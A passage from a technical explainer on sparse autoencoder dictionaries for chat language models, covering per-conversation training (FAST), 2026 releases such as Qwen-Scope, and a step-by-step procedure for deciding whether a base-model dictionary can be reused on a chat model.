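How the training text is divided also matters. Most dictionary training joins documents together and cuts the result into blocks of equal length, so tokens in one conversation can attend to an unrelated conversation before it. Li and colleagues instead processed each conversation separately, which greatly improved their dictionaries for special tokens. They call this method FAST (Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training) and compared it with block training on the Pile and block training on conversations, in seven Llama and Qwen chat models.

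The error figures in the paper's abstract cover only special tokens. Over all tokens, the gains are smaller and vary between set-ups. For a ReLU dictionary on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, FAST had 17% less error than training on the Pile but only 2% less than training on blocks of conversations, so nearly all the gain came from the choice of text. For a JumpReLU dictionary on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FAST had 35% less error than training on blocks of conversations and changed the model's predictions about a third as much, even when both methods used the same maximum length.

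Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate latents from 1 to 5, using the five texts that activated each one most strongly. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 21.1% of FAST's latents scored 4 or 5, compared with 7.0% for dictionaries trained on the Pile and 10.2% for those trained on blocks of conversations. Almost four fifths of FAST's latents still lacked a clear, consistent pattern.

They attribute the benefit to less noise during training. When they placed 512 unrelated tokens before each conversation, the training signal became noisier over the first 100 steps. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't show how much the noise affects a finished dictionary. The test conversations also came from the same collection as FAST's training data. 41 million tokens is a short run for a dictionary trained from scratch, so the advantage might shrink with more training.

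None of the baselines is a fine-tuned base dictionary, so the results don't show that training from scratch is better than fine-tuning. But the method works equally well with either. It would make sense for someone fine-tuning a base dictionary to process conversations separately, since this adds no overhead.

### What other releases in 2026 chose

Not all later releases have followed Gemma Scope 2. *Qwen-Scope*, from May 2026, covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but only the dictionaries for Qwen3.5-27B come from a chat model. According to Alibaba Cloud, all of the dictionaries were trained on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from pretraining data. The Qwen team also filtered out activations with extreme norms during training. The dictionaries may therefore reconstruct outliers badly even in the models they were trained on, and anyone who splices them into a model should keep the original activations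 at outlier positions.

The Qwen team reused the base dictionaries while fine-tuning the models. To stop a model from unexpectedly switching into Chinese, they found latents that respond to Chinese text and penalised the model when those latents became more active than usual on text in other languages. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced the share of answers that switched into Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.96% to 0.66% for Qwen3-8B. The latents evidently remained useful while the weights changed. But this use only requires a few encoder rows to detect Chinese text, so it is an easier test than reconstructing whole activations.

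In June, another group at Alibaba made nearly the opposite choice. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes dictionaries trained directly on three Qwen3 chat models, but with educational web pages as the training text. The group tested reconstruction on more such pages. Some latents could still steer the models towards refusing, so it is possible to find refusal directions using web text. The results of Kissane's group suggest that training on conversations would have produced cleaner refusal directions.

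Together, the two projects cover every layer of the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, which would allow a much more complete transfer test than any so far. But the dictionaries differ in design and training data, so a fair test would have to compare them at equal L0 and on several kinds of text.

### A short procedure for choosing

A few hundred thousand tokens are enough for a first decision.

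1. Have the chat model answer prompts that resemble the intended use, in its normal template, and process each conversation separately. For a reasoning model, include complete chains of thought.
2. Run the base dictionary on this text and record L0, unexplained variance (with the mean subtracted) and the increase in loss. Report ordinary tokens, outliers and template markers separately, and identify outliers by the length of their vectors. Measure the loss once with the original activations kept at the outliers and once with everything replaced, which shows how far errors there spread.
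3. Run a native dictionary on the same text, at a similar L0, if one exists. Otherwise, fine-tune a copy of the base dictionary on a few million tokens of other conversations and use that as a stand-in. Its advantage is a minimum estimate of what reuse costs, since a better dictionary might widen the gap.
4. Check every latent that the work depends on. Read a sample of the chat model's text on which it fires, including weak activations, and steer with it if the work makes claims about its effects.

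If the base dictionary performs nearly as well as the native one and its latents pass, there is little reason to train anything. If it fails mainly on outliers, keeping the original activations for those outliers may be enough. If a concept is missing, fine-tuning on text with many examples of it is the next step that takes the least compute, and training from scratch can wait until that fails. Researchers who mainly want to know how the two models differ should consider a crosscoder instead, such as the BatchTopK version that Minder and colleagues trained.

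Checking individual latents matters even when reconstruction is good. The Qwen team found latents that became very active when a model got stuck repeating itself, and strengthening them made normal answers repetitive. But the same latents also fired when a user asked the model to repeat a question, or when it copied out the options of a multiple-choice test. The team decided not to suppress them during training because that could have damaged a normal ability. Conversely, a poor overall score need not rule out every latent, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* suggested for Gemma's Python version.
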